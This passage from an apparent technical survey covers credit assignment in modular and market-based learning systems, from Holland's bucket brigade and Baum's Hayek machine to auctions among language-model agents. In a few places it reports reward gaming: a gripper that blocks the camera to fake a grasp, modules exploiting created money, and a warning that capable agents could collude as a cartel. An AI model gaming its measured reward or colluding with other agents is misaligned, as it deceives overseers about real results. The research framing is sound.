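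*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (November 2026) adds a bonus for exploration and predicts how large it must be to prevent collapse. The researchers tested this on a small model that answered 64 multiple-choice questions with single letters. Every run with a bonus at 0.8 times the predicted threshold collapsed, and none did at about 1.2 times. This is good evidence that a designer can prevent collapse in a simple setting. The bonus doesn't make the majority answer right, though, because it contains no information about which letter is correct.

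He et al. see more promise in external checks that are easier than the task itself. In a number puzzle, for example, finding a sequence of operations that reaches the target is hard, but a program can check a proposed sequence immediately. In a first test, training with this kind of reward kept improving the model without the usual collapse. Shafayat et al. suggest a more modest use of outside information: stopping training when accuracy on a small set of questions with known answers begins to fall.

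These experiments used models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the best current ones. A stronger model would start with better majority answers, which should increase the early gains or delay the collapse. But the proofs don't depend on model size, and a rule that rewards agreement still gives full reward when the answers agree but are wrong.

### Is conservation the right test?

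Conservation rules out minting, so it would have stopped A and B from turning 10 into 100. But it doesn't stop parasites, since P did well in a system that conserved every payment. It doesn't stop capture either, because a trader can buy votes with money it earned legitimately.

Conservation also rules out some harmless schemes. Broadcasting, for example, gives each of the three modules the full reward of 10. This is harmless because a module can receive more only if the whole robot earns more. A useless fourth module would also receive 10, but without reducing the others' rewards, and it could do nothing to increase its own. It would cause trouble only if the builder used total credit to decide which modules to keep.

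A more exact condition is that no module can raise its credit without raising external reward. Let b_i be module i's behaviour and b_−i the behaviour of all the others. Let C_i be module i's average credit and G the average external reward. Then for any change from b_i to b_i′,

$$C_i(b_i', b_{-i}) > C_i(b_i, b_{-i}) \ \Rightarrow\ G(b_i', b_{-i}) > G(b_i, b_{-i})$$

This is essentially Wolpert and Tumer's requirement for private rewards chosen by a designer, applied to credit from any source. It distinguishes between cases that look the same under conservation.

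| Arrangement | Is credit conserved? | Can a module gain credit without raising external reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares of the external reward | Yes | No |
| Bucket brigade with the copying rule P | Yes | Yes |
| Broadcast reward | No | No |
| Difference rewards | No | No |
| Loop in which modules set their own factors | No | Yes |
| Self-grades used as reward | No | Yes |

P fails because it can raise its credit from 0 to 5 per trial by sending a message that brings in no apples. Under a difference reward, P would receive nothing, since the robot does just as well without it. But B would also receive nothing while P is there to replace it, even though the robot needs at least one of them.

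The condition is also too weak to ensure learning. A module that receives a credit of 5 whatever it does satisfies the condition but has nothing to learn from. Credit must also rise when a module's change actually helps, by enough to stand out from the noise.

Another gap appears when several modules change at once. Suppose A and B grade each other, and neither grade affects the grader's own reward. Neither can raise its own reward alone, but if both start giving full marks, both gain. Majority voting makes joint changes easy, because all 32 answers come from the same weights and a single update shifts them together. A safe system would need the condition to hold for groups of modules that can learn together.

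Finally, the condition works only if the external reward measures the right thing. Africa and Ting mention a robotic gripper that learned to position itself between a camera and an object, so that it appeared to have grasped the object. If the fruit-picking robot's reward came from a camera above the basket, C could learn the same trick. Its credit and the external reward would rise together, and checking how A, B and C pass credit to one another would not reveal that the basket was empty.

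## Which rules keep payments tied to real contributions?

In the bucket brigade, the copying rule P could collect half of C's payment because Holland's system pays every rule that posted the right message. Eric Baum of the NEC Research Institute designed an economy in which a module has to buy its place before it can earn anything. He called it the Hayek machine, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes the most extensively tested version.

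### One owner at a time

Each module in the Hayek machine is a small program with its own wealth. The machine repeatedly auctions the right to act, as in the market that Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe. The highest bidder pays the previous owner, acts, keeps any external reward and collects the next winning bid. To choose its bid, each module simulates its actions on the current situation and estimates what the result would be worth. It bids that estimate, or all its wealth if it has less.

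Suppose A, B and C in the fruit-picking robot bid 2, 5 and 9, and an apple lands in the basket. A has no previous owner to pay, so its bid of 2 leaves the system.

| | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 from B | 3 |
| B | 5 | 9 from C | 4 |
| C | 9 | 10 from outside | 1 |

The profits add up to 8, which is the external reward minus A's payment. If the gripper slips, A and B still make their profits, but C loses 9. So C has a reason to bid only for situations where it is likely to succeed.

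In the Hayek machine, unlike in Holland's system, a module's bid is not a fixed fraction of its wealth. This helps with Grefenstette's losing rule, which earned its income from a finishing rule that bid the same in winning and lost positions. A new finishing rule could bid 990 in winning positions and nothing in lost ones. It would outbid the old finishing rule in every winning position, and the old rule would buy only lost ones until it went broke. The losing rule would then have no buyer. But this works only if such a finishing rule appears.

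### What the two rules prevent

The first rule is conservation of money, so A and B can't increase their combined wealth by selling the right to act back and forth. The rule also covers new modules, which is where conservation probably failed in Holland's economy. A module whose wealth exceeds ten times a standard endowment creates a mutated copy of itself and pays the copy's endowment out of its own wealth. In return it receives a tenth of the copy's profits plus a small fixed sum.

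The second rule is that everything of value has an owner, and nobody can take it without the owner's consent. An owner that doesn't want to sell can outbid everyone else at no cost, because it pays itself. In Holland's system, all the rules active when a reward arrives share it. Suppose a useless rule fires alongside C and jogs the arm, so that the average reward falls from 10 to 8. The two rules get 4 each, so the useless one gains 4 despite reducing the robot's reward. Under the ownership rule, the useless rule would first have to buy the right to act from B.

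One problem with ownership is that an owner could hold on to the right and do nothing, even though it would lose what it had paid. The robot would then lose the apple. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest charging the owner a small rent at every step, set as a fixed fraction of its wealth.

### Can a useless newcomer make money?

Suppose C succeeds in 95% of trials, earns an average reward of 9.5, and bids 9. To act between B and C, a newcomer has to outbid C, say with 9.1. If the newcomer does nothing useful, C will still bid only 9 in the next auction, and the newcomer loses 0.1. If it steadies the branch so that C always succeeds, C can afford to bid 9.5. The newcomer then earns 0.4, and the robot earns an extra 0.5 per trial. Baum and Durdanovic conclude that if every module accepts only profitable deals, a newcomer can make money only by increasing what the whole system earns from outside.

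This is strictly true only once prices have risen to match values. In the table, B pays 5 for something it resells for 9, so an exact copy of B could bid 6 and earn 3 without improving the harvest. The copy does no harm, since it does B's job and passes more of the money to A. Once the price reaches 9, another copy can earn nothing. Baum's first description of the machine, *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), accordingly lets a newcomer enter only if its expected earnings are higher than those of its direct competitors.

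Bad luck can also eliminate profitable modules. The Hayek machine removes a module when its wealth falls below its starting endowment. A newcomer as good as C that pays 9 per trial gains 1 with each success and loses 9 with each failure, for an average gain of 0.5 per trial. But it survives its first failure only if it has at least nine successes beforehand. The probability of that is 63%, so the machine would discard more than a third of such newcomers.

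A bad newcomer can be lucky in the same way. One that succeeds only 85% of the time loses 0.5 per trial on average, but has a 23% chance of succeeding in its first nine trials. It is much less likely to breed through luck, because with an endowment of 10 it would first have to gain more than 90, which has a probability of less than one in 5,000.

Old wealth causes more trouble. Suppose a module has saved 200, and the situations it buys for 10 are now worth only 6 to it. It can keep winning auctions for 48 trials before the machine removes it, and better modules may get no chance to act in the meantime. Endowments cause smaller losses, since a newcomer can waste only what its parent gave it, but these losses are frequent. Baum and Durdanovic report that newcomers often caused failures during training, so the system performed better whenever module creation was turned off.

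### Blocks, cubes and parked cars

Baum and Durdanovic's main test was Blocks World, a puzzle with four stacks of coloured blocks. The learner has to copy the first stack's pattern onto the second, moving one block at a time and using the remaining two for temporary storage, and then declare that it has finished. A correct copy of n blocks earns n, and anything else earns nothing. The learner started with random programs and practised on small stacks before larger ones.

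In the best run, the machine solved almost 90% of problems with 200 blocks and three colours, using hundreds of modules in sequence. A few modules cleared wrong blocks from the second stack. About a thousand others each added blocks to it in a different way, and a third group signalled that the problem was finished. Bids rose with the number of correct blocks, so the module that made the most progress tended to win each auction. The machine had in effect divided the problem into subgoals, although it was rewarded only at the end.

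The best rival method, a neural network trained by temporal-difference learning, solved problems of up to about 8 blocks when both it and the Hayek machine had a ready-made function that counted the correct blocks. Without this function, the Hayek machine reached about 50 blocks and the neural network 4. The network had an easier task because the researchers told it when it had finished, but its input included only the top five blocks of each stack, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the payments. Genetic programming, which breeds whole programs, offers a fairer comparison because it used the same programming language as the Hayek machine. Its best run solved 70% of problems with three blocks and 30% with four.

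On Rubik's Cube, the machine received a reward for each piece it solved in a fixed order. It learned to place about 10 of the 20 movable pieces, then stopped improving. Placing each further piece needed a longer sequence of turns that didn't undo earlier progress. Payments can reward a useful module only after it exists, and random mutation was unlikely to produce one that could carry out such a sequence.

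Baum and Durdanovic tried to speed up the search by paying modules for creating other good modules. After a week, this version did 30% to 50% better than one that replaced the created modules with random mutations, so the creators had learned something useful. But they used so much computing time that the system did no better than the simpler version without them.

The third test was Rush Hour, a puzzle about moving cars back and forth to let one out of a crowded car park. Over several runs, the machine solved 15 of the 40 commercial puzzles, though never more than 9 in one run. Genetic programming solved none. In one solution, the modules paid 6.75, 7.37, 9.21 and 13.74 for the right to act, and the last one earned a reward of 13. The first three made a profit. The last lost 0.74 but survived because it made money on other puzzles.

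### What happened without the rules

To test property rights, Baum and Durdanovic chose each auction's winner at random, with higher bids more likely to win, as in Wilson's ZCS, so an owner could no longer refuse a low offer. This version never solved problems with more than six blocks, even with the function that counted correct blocks, and made no progress on Rubik's Cube.

Weaker ownership may not fully explain this large effect, because random choice also adds mistakes. If the best module won 99% of auctions and every other winner ruined the attempt, a chain of 200 auctions would succeed only 13% of the time.

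When new modules received money from outside the system, or when a programming error created money, the modules quickly learned to exploit it and stopped cooperating on the puzzles. Losing money was harmful too. The machine taxed each module for computing time, at a millionth of a unit per instruction in the published program. When the tax was much higher, the economy collapsed into essentially random modules. Baum and Durdanovic give no figures for the runs with created money, so those runs are weaker evidence than the test of property rights.

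The rules also limit which programs can survive. A module that needs to act first may have to bid high to win, but it will go broke unless later modules bid more on average. A human programmer could easily write a set of modules that solves a problem but can't survive in the market.

### Selling a memory

In the puzzles so far, the current situation contained everything a module needed to know. In *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2001) tested a maze where the current situation wasn't enough. A traveller starts on the left or the right and has to reach food in the middle. On the way, it passes through one of two places that look identical, but it has to turn east in one and west in the other. The researchers added a memory holding a single 0 or 1 that the modules could read and change.

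After about 1,000 attempts, the machine reliably found the food. Some modules only wrote to the memory. They bought the right to act, stored a 0 or a 1 depending on the starting side, then sold that right to a module that could now tell the two places apart. The population had at times exceeded 1,000 modules, but only 8 remained at the end. All 8 bid 100, the full value of the reward, while the wealth of those on the route ranged from about 104 to 951.

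The solution included an unnecessary step: from one starting point, a module could set the memory to 1 and another could then change it back to 0. Both modules bought the right to act for 100 and sold it for 100, so neither lost money on the detour. The same is true of long detours in Holland's scheme.

Kwee and colleagues had more trouble with Blocks World. They rebuilt a later version of the Hayek machine. Baum and Durdanovic had reported a set of five modules for that version that could solve stacks of any height. When given those five modules, the rebuilt program reached 30 blocks within 1,000 problems. Progress slowed considerably once the modules were allowed to produce new modules, probably because the new ones kept outbidding those that worked. When it started without the five modules, the program typically got stuck at 5 blocks.

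Kwee and colleagues' version differed from Baum and Durdanovic's in several ways. For example, it paid a fixed reward for every problem and allowed each module only one rule. Its failure therefore doesn't refute the original result. But Kwee and colleagues found the machine hard to reproduce and sensitive to its settings, whereas Baum and Durdanovic had described their versions as largely robust.

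### When honest bidding is best

Baum had observed that modules should bid the true value of acting, but the auction didn't make this the best choice. If acting is worth 8 to C and the next-highest bid is 4, C gains more by paying 4.1 than by paying 8. B then receives too little, and so does A.

*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik et al., 2020) instead uses a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If acting is again worth 8 to C, C does best to bid 8, whatever the others bid. Bidding 10 instead would change the outcome only if the best rival bid were between 8 and 10, and C would then pay more than 8. Bidding 6 would change it only if the best rival bid were between 6 and 8, and C would then miss a profitable purchase.

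The true value of letting module i act in situation s is the total reward the system can expect if i acts now and the best module acts at every later step. If every module bids this value, the highest bidder is always the best choice, and the system behaves as well as possible.

A module doesn't know this value at first, but it can learn from the market. The winner's profit is

$$U_i = r + \gamma \max_k b_k(s') - \max_{j \ne i} b_j(s)$$

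Here r is the external reward, s′ is the next situation, b_k(s′) is module k's bid for it, and γ is a discount factor. The first two terms are the winner's income, and the last is the second-highest bid, which the winner pays. If later modules bid true values, the income averages out to the true value of acting now. Honest bidding by everyone is therefore an equilibrium, in which no module can gain by changing only its own bids.

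If the task has a fixed last step, the argument can also work backwards from that step. At the last step, the value is only the external reward, so honest bidding is best. At the step before, modules can rely on honest bids at the last step, and so on back to the start. Chang and colleagues prove that honest bidding is the only equilibrium left if modules rule out, step by step, any bid that never does better than some other bid and sometimes does worse.

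However, money is not conserved under second prices. If C bids 10 and its nearest rival bids 4, C pays 4 but B receives 10, so the sale creates 6. C could even bid 100 and still pay 4, and B would receive 100. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. They remedy it by giving every module a duplicate that can do the same thing. C and its duplicate both value the right at 10 and bid 10, so the winner pays 10 and B receives 10.

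The theorem guarantees that honest bidding is an equilibrium, but not that learners will reach it. Suppose acting is worth 1 to one module and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first module wins and pays nothing. The second would have to pay 100 to win, so neither has a reason to change, although the wrong module acts every time. Adding a duplicate of each module wouldn't change this if the duplicates learned separately and also bid 0. In the experiments, though, each module shared a bidding network with its duplicate, so a module that learned to bid 100 would soon have paid about 100 to outbid its duplicate.

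The theorem also assumes that the situation contains all the relevant information and that one module acts at a time. The modules have fixed behavior and learn only when to bid, whereas Baum's machine also had to discover its modules.

### Testing the duplicates

Chang and colleagues compared three payment schemes in a corridor where modules could move left or right. The only reward was 0.8 for reaching the right-hand end. The bids were partly random, so two duplicates rarely bid the same amount, and it still mattered which bid the seller received.

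| Scheme | Buyer pays | Seller receives | Bids with duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket brigade | Highest bid | Highest bid | Further from the true values |
| Ordinary second-price | Second-highest | Highest | Near the true values, but with a bubble |
| Conserving second-price | Second-highest | Second-highest | Closest to the true values |

In the bubble, the module for moving left outbid the one for moving right. The conserving scheme also learned fastest. Without duplicates, bids in both conserving schemes fell almost to zero. In the second-price version, bids fell because the seller received only what the next-best module would pay, and this loss compounded at every step back from the reward.

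A smaller example shows how underpayment can lead to the wrong behaviour. At position 1, one module can earn 0.5 by moving to position 0, where a second module can earn another 0.5 by moving back. Or the second module can stay at position 1 and earn 0.3 each time. Moving back and forth is better because it earns 0.5 per step. Without duplicates, only the second module has reason to bid at position 0, so the second-highest bid there is 0. The first module receives nothing for moving there and bids only 0.5 at position 1. The second module bids almost 0.8 because it expects to sell position 1 back to itself, so the system stays at position 1. With duplicates, the first module receives a proper price for position 0, and the system learned to do better.

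In a harder test, the modules rotated or shifted images of handwritten digits until a separate classifier could recognise them. The system had to choose two of six transformations, and it earned a reward only when the final classification was correct. It succeeded about 93% of the time. All these tests used a small, ready-made set of actions, so they are evidence that the method can choose among existing skills, but not that it can create new ones.

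### Changing one module without disturbing the others

*Decentralized reinforcement learning* (Chang and Kaushik, 2020) compares ordinary reinforcement learning to a command economy, in which a single objective adjusts every part. In a market, each module learns from its own sales, so it might be easier to change one module without spoiling the rest. *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into a test for learning rules.

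Suppose the robot's gripper needs a new technique for pears, but A and B already do their jobs well. Credit assignment is modular if each correction can be worked out separately from what happened and how the modules currently behave. Formally, if δ_t is the correction for the decision at step t, x is the record of the attempt and f is the set of current modules, then

$$I(\delta_1, \dots, \delta_T \mid x, f) = 0$$

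up to a constant. I measures how much shorter a description of the corrections becomes when they are described together instead of separately. Nobody can calculate this in general, but a designer can inspect the learning rule for a hidden quantity that feeds into several corrections at once.

Policy-gradient methods fail this test because they turn scores into probabilities that must add up to 1, which makes each correction depend on all the scores. Methods that use the same sum of later rewards to evaluate several decisions also fail. One-step temporal-difference learning passes if the system doesn't revisit situations within an attempt and the modules don't share weights. The second-price market with duplicates is a method of this kind, in which the payment for each sale depends only on the next situation, its reward and the current bids.

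The researchers then trained systems on tasks with two or three decisions and changed one decision. The market adapted faster than PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, in all nine changed tasks, although both had learned the original tasks at similar speeds. When only the last of three decisions changed, the market adapted 13.9 times as fast as PPO. A version of PPO with a separate network for each action adapted at a speed between the two. It temporarily unlearned the first two decisions, which were still correct.

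In another test, the systems learned one task, then a second, and then returned to the first. The market relearned the first task more than ten times as fast as PPO, but so did PPO with separate networks. Separate networks seem to have mattered more here than independent corrections. The tasks were tiny, and the comparison covered only methods that learn from their own current behaviour, so it is unclear how far the advantage extends.

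### Trading more than the right to act

Selling a single right to act keeps ownership clear, but only one module can work at a time, and each bidder has to value the whole situation. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call this a deep market. In 2025 they proposed a wide market, where the situation consists of many goods and modules can own different goods at the same time. In the robot, one module might buy camera images and sell fruit locations while another buys battery charge and sells arm movements. Neither would need to estimate the value of the whole harvest, and both could work at once.

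At each step, the market has to find a price for every good and divide the goods among the modules. If v_i(g) is what a bundle of goods g is worth to module i, and p is the list of prices, module i should receive the bundle

$$g_i = \arg\max_g \,[\,v_i(g) - p \cdot g\,]$$

Each module gets the bundle with the greatest value minus cost, and together the bundles must include all the goods. Each module then transforms only what it owns.

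Finding such prices is much harder than holding an auction, particularly when goods are useful only together. Suppose C needs signals from two detectors, which are worth 10 together and nothing separately. Another module needs only one signal, and either would be worth 6 to it. The best division gives both signals to C. But each signal must be priced at 6 or more to keep the other module from buying one, and the pair would then cost C at least 12, so no prices work if the signals can't be split. The proposal allows goods to be divided into small quantities, but even then the calculation is often impractical. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore assume that the market has a method for finding prices.

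Ownership also becomes less clear, because modules bid on what they can observe but their actions may affect things they can't. If one module owns the view of a branch and another owns the arm, it isn't obvious which owns an apple hidden behind a leaf. Auctioning the whole situation avoids this problem because the winner owns everything in it, including the hidden parts.

The wide market has not yet been tested in experiments. The paper that proposes it suggests using language models as the traders. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Qu and colleagues have since built a society of agents that bid for control and pay each other.

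## What happens when the modules are language models?

A language model can read the auction rules, estimate what its own work is worth and deliberately choose a bid, while a rule in a classifier system has no information about the economy it belongs to. A language model can also do useful work from the start, whereas the Hayek machine had to wait for mutation to produce a useful program. And because a model's behaviour depends on its prompt (its written instructions) as well as its weights, a system can improve with the weights fixed, by rewriting prompts or letting wealth determine which modules stay.

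So far, though, the models haven't been good at bidding. Qi and colleagues tried letting them choose their own bids in *Economy of Minds*, but a fixed rule worked better. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) used language models for the tasks but left the bidding to small trained networks, because language models judge their own costs and chances of success poorly.

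### An economy of prompts

In the economy that Qi and colleagues built, every agent uses the same frozen language model but has its own prompts. One prompt describes when the agent should act, and another describes what it should do. Each agent also has its own wealth and a fixed bid.

At each step of a task, the model checks the current state against each agent's first prompt to decide which agents are eligible. The highest bidder among them then pays the previous winner and acts, as in the Hayek machine. When the task ends, the last agent to act receives the external reward.

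Agents also pay rent from time to time, and the system removes any agent that runs out of money. A language model then writes replacements, either by varying the richest agent's prompts or by correcting a bankrupt agent's prompts.

When a newcomer is first eligible, it bids slightly more than its strongest rival and keeps that bid permanently. Suppose C bids 9 and a newcomer bids 9.1. If the newcomer brings in 10 on average, it gains 0.9 each time, while C stops winning and loses its savings to rent. Later newcomers bid a little more, until one bids more than acting is worth and goes broke. Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid ends up at most one bid increment below the true value. The proof requires that situations recur with stable payoffs and that a nearly ideal agent has some chance of appearing whenever bids are too low. The second condition assumes much of what the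 system has to discover, although a language model that can read about a failure should find a remedy more often than random mutation does.

Two features could bring back old problems. First, an agent bids the same amount whenever it is eligible, just as the finishing rule did when it supported Grefenstette's losing rule. The only remedy is a first prompt narrow enough to keep the agent out of bad situations. Second, the Hayek machine made parents pay for their offspring, but the published procedure here does not, so new agents can bring unearned money into the economy.

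Capable agents might also collude. Payments within a group don't change its total wealth, so bankruptcy is sure to eliminate the group only if every part of it that could survive loses money in its dealings with everyone outside that part. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that a profitable cartel could persist or even become a monopoly.

### What the economy added

Qi and colleagues limited most of the agents. In mathematics, each one planned, carried out or checked a single step in at most 256 tokens. In financial research, each had only one of four tools. The researchers compared these populations with other methods, including single agents without such limits.

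| Task | Economy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 57.0% | 51.9% (single agent) |
| Questions about company filings | 60.0% | 50.0% (agents that debate) |
| Open-ended science problems, mean | 8.5% | 1.8% (self-improving agents) |
| Chip design, energy × delay (lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1 (single agent) |
| Cost of moving data between clouds, mean | 673 | 930 (evolutionary coding agent) |

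The mathematics agents started at only 15.9%, so the economy clearly learned. Its best result was 57.0%, but its mean was 43.9%, which is worse than the single agent. The financial test had 20 questions, so the lead there is two questions. In chip design, an earlier method without language models scored 80.2. The single agent achieved about nine tenths of the improvement over that score, and the economy added the rest.

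Removing parts of the economy gives a better idea of what mattered. These are the results for the financial questions:

| Version | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Full economy | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| No auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| No variations on rich agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No corrected versions of failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |

The auction added 4.5 points to the mean, while correcting failed agents added 26.5. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from rewriting prompts. Credit still contributes, because wealth determines which agents the system copies or replaces. But no version kept the rewriting while ranking agents by something simpler than wealth, such as the average result of the tasks they worked on.

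In the science problems, one agent carried out the next step of a derivation, and its prompt began with four general instructions. Through rewriting, its descendants' prompts grew to eight specific checks, such as comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns and substituting the answer into the original equations. These descendants contributed to nine of the eleven successful attempts in a run of 40 training tasks. The checks came from tasks in fields such as cosmology and pharmacology, but they also helped with a later problem in spectroscopy.

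Access to all four financial tools did not guarantee an agent wealth. When the researchers added such an agent, it multiplied briefly and then fell back to a single copy, while some of the specialists with one tool grew to between five and eight copies.

### Selling a half-finished task

Gemp and colleagues treat each agent as a business that has to cover its costs. The agent that wins the auction at step t makes a profit of

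$$U_t = r_t + P_{\text{in}} - P_{\text{out}}$$

P_out is what the agent pays for the half-finished task, and P_in is what the next agent pays for it. Until the last step, the reward r_t is negative because it consists only of the cost of running the model. If agent B buys the task for 5, spends 1 on computation and sells the task for 9, B makes 3.

The second-price theorem relied on a duplicate of every module to make prices match values. Gemp and colleagues point out that no owner would want to supply a duplicate, because the winner would then pay what the task is worth to it and make no profit. They instead gave each job to several agents with different costs or prompts.

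They also preferred a first-price auction, in which the winner pays its own bid, as in the Hayek machine. An agent that bids its full estimate of the task's value then earns nothing, so each agent learns to bid a fraction ξ of its estimate. If C expects to receive 10 and ξ is 0.9, it bids 9 and keeps 1. One learning rule, mirror descent, lowers ξ after a win and raises it after a loss.

The first test was a simulated translation network, where each agent could move a task from one language to another at a cost, and the last agent earned $1. With only one agent for each link, a buyer without rivals learned to pay almost nothing. Its suppliers could no longer cover their costs and went bankrupt. Their bankruptcies left other buyers without rivals, until the network failed. The second-price auction that conserves money failed in the same way. The ordinary second-price auction avoided this only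 because the platform made up the difference, which reached $0.88 for a single sale.

Competition between at least two agents per link fixed the problem, and the market could then find the cheapest route from French to Korean, through Spanish and English, for $0.04. In the fruit-picking robot, B would therefore need two possible buyers, because C has no reason to pay a fair price for B's signal if no other module can use it.

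The learned bids also departed from the theory in several ways:

- Thompson sampling draws its bid at random around an estimate of the best rival bid. Even when the estimate is exact, it loses half of its auctions.
- A method meant to maximise expected profit tended to bid slightly too low. When it lost, it treated the loss as confirmation of its estimate and stopped exploring.
- PPO judges each profit against its recent average. As competition reduced profits, even a win looked disappointing, so PPO learned to bid less when it needed to bid more.

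The first two methods did poorly with two competitors per link, but all the methods worked with four.

In a more realistic test, two competing agents searched each of four collections of documents about invented companies. Other agents could buy the collected facts and write the answer.

| Method | Correct | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, small model | 48.4% | 0.035 cents |
| Single agent, large model | 78.8% | 1.060 cents |
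| Market of small models, PPO | 40.0% | 0.053 cents |
| Market of small models, mirror descent | 73.4% | 0.102 cents |

Bidding clearly mattered, because the same agents did 33 points better under one bidding rule than under the other. But before each auction, another language model rated how useful each agent would be, from 0 to 10. The researchers instructed it to rate the answer-writer 0 or 1 until the necessary facts were available, so they had already supplied much of the right order. The comparison doesn't include a system that picks the highest-rated agent, which would show what the payments added.

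On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, the market answered 85.0% correctly and a single agent 84.8%, but the market cost about eight times as much.

The best evidence for the market comes from competition mathematics. Some agents proposed solutions, others checked or revised them, and a submitter could buy the current solution and hand it in. The market solved 74.8% of problems with an average of 0.28 revisions per problem. Always revising twice solved 71.8%, and a language model that decided when to revise solved 72.6% with 0.24 revisions. The market did better because its learned prices were a better guide to when another revision was worthwhile, not because it revised more.

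### Equal shares against finer credit

Payments are only one way to divide a result among the parts of a language-model system. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AEL*, compared several ways of dividing credit within one agent, which has a planner, a set of tools and a memory. The agent manages a portfolio of ten stocks, and its score is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by how much returns vary. The study defines four basic measures:

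- *Uniform credit* gives all three modules the same share.
- *Structural credit* uses the record of what each module did. If eight of twelve tools predicted the right direction and four the wrong one, the tools receive (8 − 4)/12, or 0.33.
- *Counterfactual credit* is the actual score minus the score with a default version of the module. This is a difference reward.
- *Shapley credit*, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, averages what a module adds over every order in which the modules could join.

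For module m in a system of n modules, Shapley credit is

$$\phi_m = \sum_{S \not\ni m} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{m\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where v(S) is the score of a group S working without the others, and |S| is the size of the group. With three modules, the system has to evaluate eight groups.

The robot needs all three of A, B and C to earn anything, so whichever joins last adds the whole 10. Each joins last in a third of the orders, so each receives a Shapley credit of 3.33. These credits add up to 10, whereas difference rewards would add up to 30. Adding the copying rule P changes the credits to 0.83 each for B and P and 4.17 each for A and C. The total is still 10, but P gains 0.83 even though the robot collects no more apples. The Shapley method therefore conserves credit but fails the stricter test that no module can gain without raising the external reward.

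Uniform credit, which gives equal shares, did better than finer credit. Over five runs, the average Sharpe ratio was 2.13 with uniform credit, 1.49 with credit assigned by a language model, and 1.04 with a blend of 20% structural, 30% counterfactual and 50% Shapley credit. Xu and colleagues also give figures from before and after they fixed errors in their credit code. These don't match the main results, but uniform credit comes first in every set.

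This is weak evidence against Shapley credit, because the study tested the finer measures only as a blend and ran for only 28 test episodes. More importantly, the main system kept its planner and tools fixed and used credit only to learn how to use memory, so calculating the planner's credit could not improve the planner. A fair test of structural credit would need several modules that learn, but when Xu and colleagues let the system change its planner or select its tools, performance fell sharply. They attribute this to having too little data for so many choices.

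### Moving a reward back to its causes

Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026), in *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, use a language model to divide credit among moments instead of modules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the record of an attempt and lists which earlier events helped to cause each important event, with a weight between 0 and 1 for each cause. A simple program then passes the reward backwards along these links. If an event holds an amount m, a cause c with weight w_c receives

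$$m \times \frac{w_c}{\sum_{c'} w_{c'}}$$

The program ignores causes below a minimum weight. The shares add up to m at every step. A depth limit sets the maximum number of links the reward can cross.

Suppose an apple lands in the basket and the robot receives 10. The model lists C's grip as a cause with weight 0.9 and B's "ripe" signal as a cause with weight 0.6, so the grip receives 6 and the signal receives 4. If the limit is one link, the reward stays there. Otherwise, the program moves the 6 to B's signal, the only cause the model lists for C's grip, and the 4 to A's signal, the only cause it lists for B's signal.

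| Depth limit | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

An event that has causes of its own passes on everything it receives. At a depth of 3, A therefore receives the whole reward, and C learns nothing from an apple it picked.

Corcoll and colleagues used a depth of 1 in Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools. The learner received its entire reward at the end of each episode. Standard PPO scored close to random play. With episodes of up to 150 steps, the new method did about as well as LaRe, an earlier method that also uses a language model to assign credit. With up to 1,000 steps, it scored about twice as much as LaRe. In WordCraft, where players combine items to make new ones, every method could learn two-step recipes. On three-step recipes, only the new method came close to a version that was given the true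 causes.

These are good tests of credit assignment, because the learner and the total reward stayed the same. But the explanations also added knowledge that the learner lacked. In simulated film recommendations, the method did better than dividing the reward equally among the steps, and better than the same method with the film titles hidden. On a set of short videos that the model received only as anonymous codes, the method did worse than ordinary step-by-step rewards.

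A larger gain on the same videos came from limiting repetition, not from moving rewards. In the simulation, users left when recommendations became too repetitive. The language model inferred a rule against recommending videos similar to the last five, which raised the average return from 3.8 to 6.7. Extending the rule to the whole session raised the return to 13.2.

### Credit or computation?

Adding agents usually adds computation, so a fair comparison has to hold one of the two fixed. Among these four studies, the evidence that credit helps is strongest in Crafter and WordCraft, and fairly good for the mathematics market. Xu and colleagues found no benefit from finer credit. The economy of prompts is harder to judge. On the cloud task, it reduced the cost to 673, while repeated attempts by teams that did not evolve reduced it only to 999. This rules out the number of attempts as the main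 explanation, but each attempt in the economy also started from its last working program, which could help any search.

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of computation more directly in *Avalon-M1*. They trained a language model to work as an organisation in which a chief executive hires up to eight specialists, who communicate through a message board. Every agent learned from the same signal, based on how well the whole organisation did compared with other attempts at the task, and none received separate credit. The average score on 16 new sets of tasks still rose from 46.3% to 51.8% during training.

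With eight specialists, the trained model beat its single-agent version on 12 of these 16 sets, by an average of 3.6 points over all 16. But a single agent made to write as much as the whole organisation recovered about four fifths of the gain on the sets where the organisation had been ahead. Having the model choose the best of eight independent attempts also came within a point of the organisation on average. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from extra computation. The organisation's main advantage was speed, since it took about a third as long as the single agent that wrote as much.

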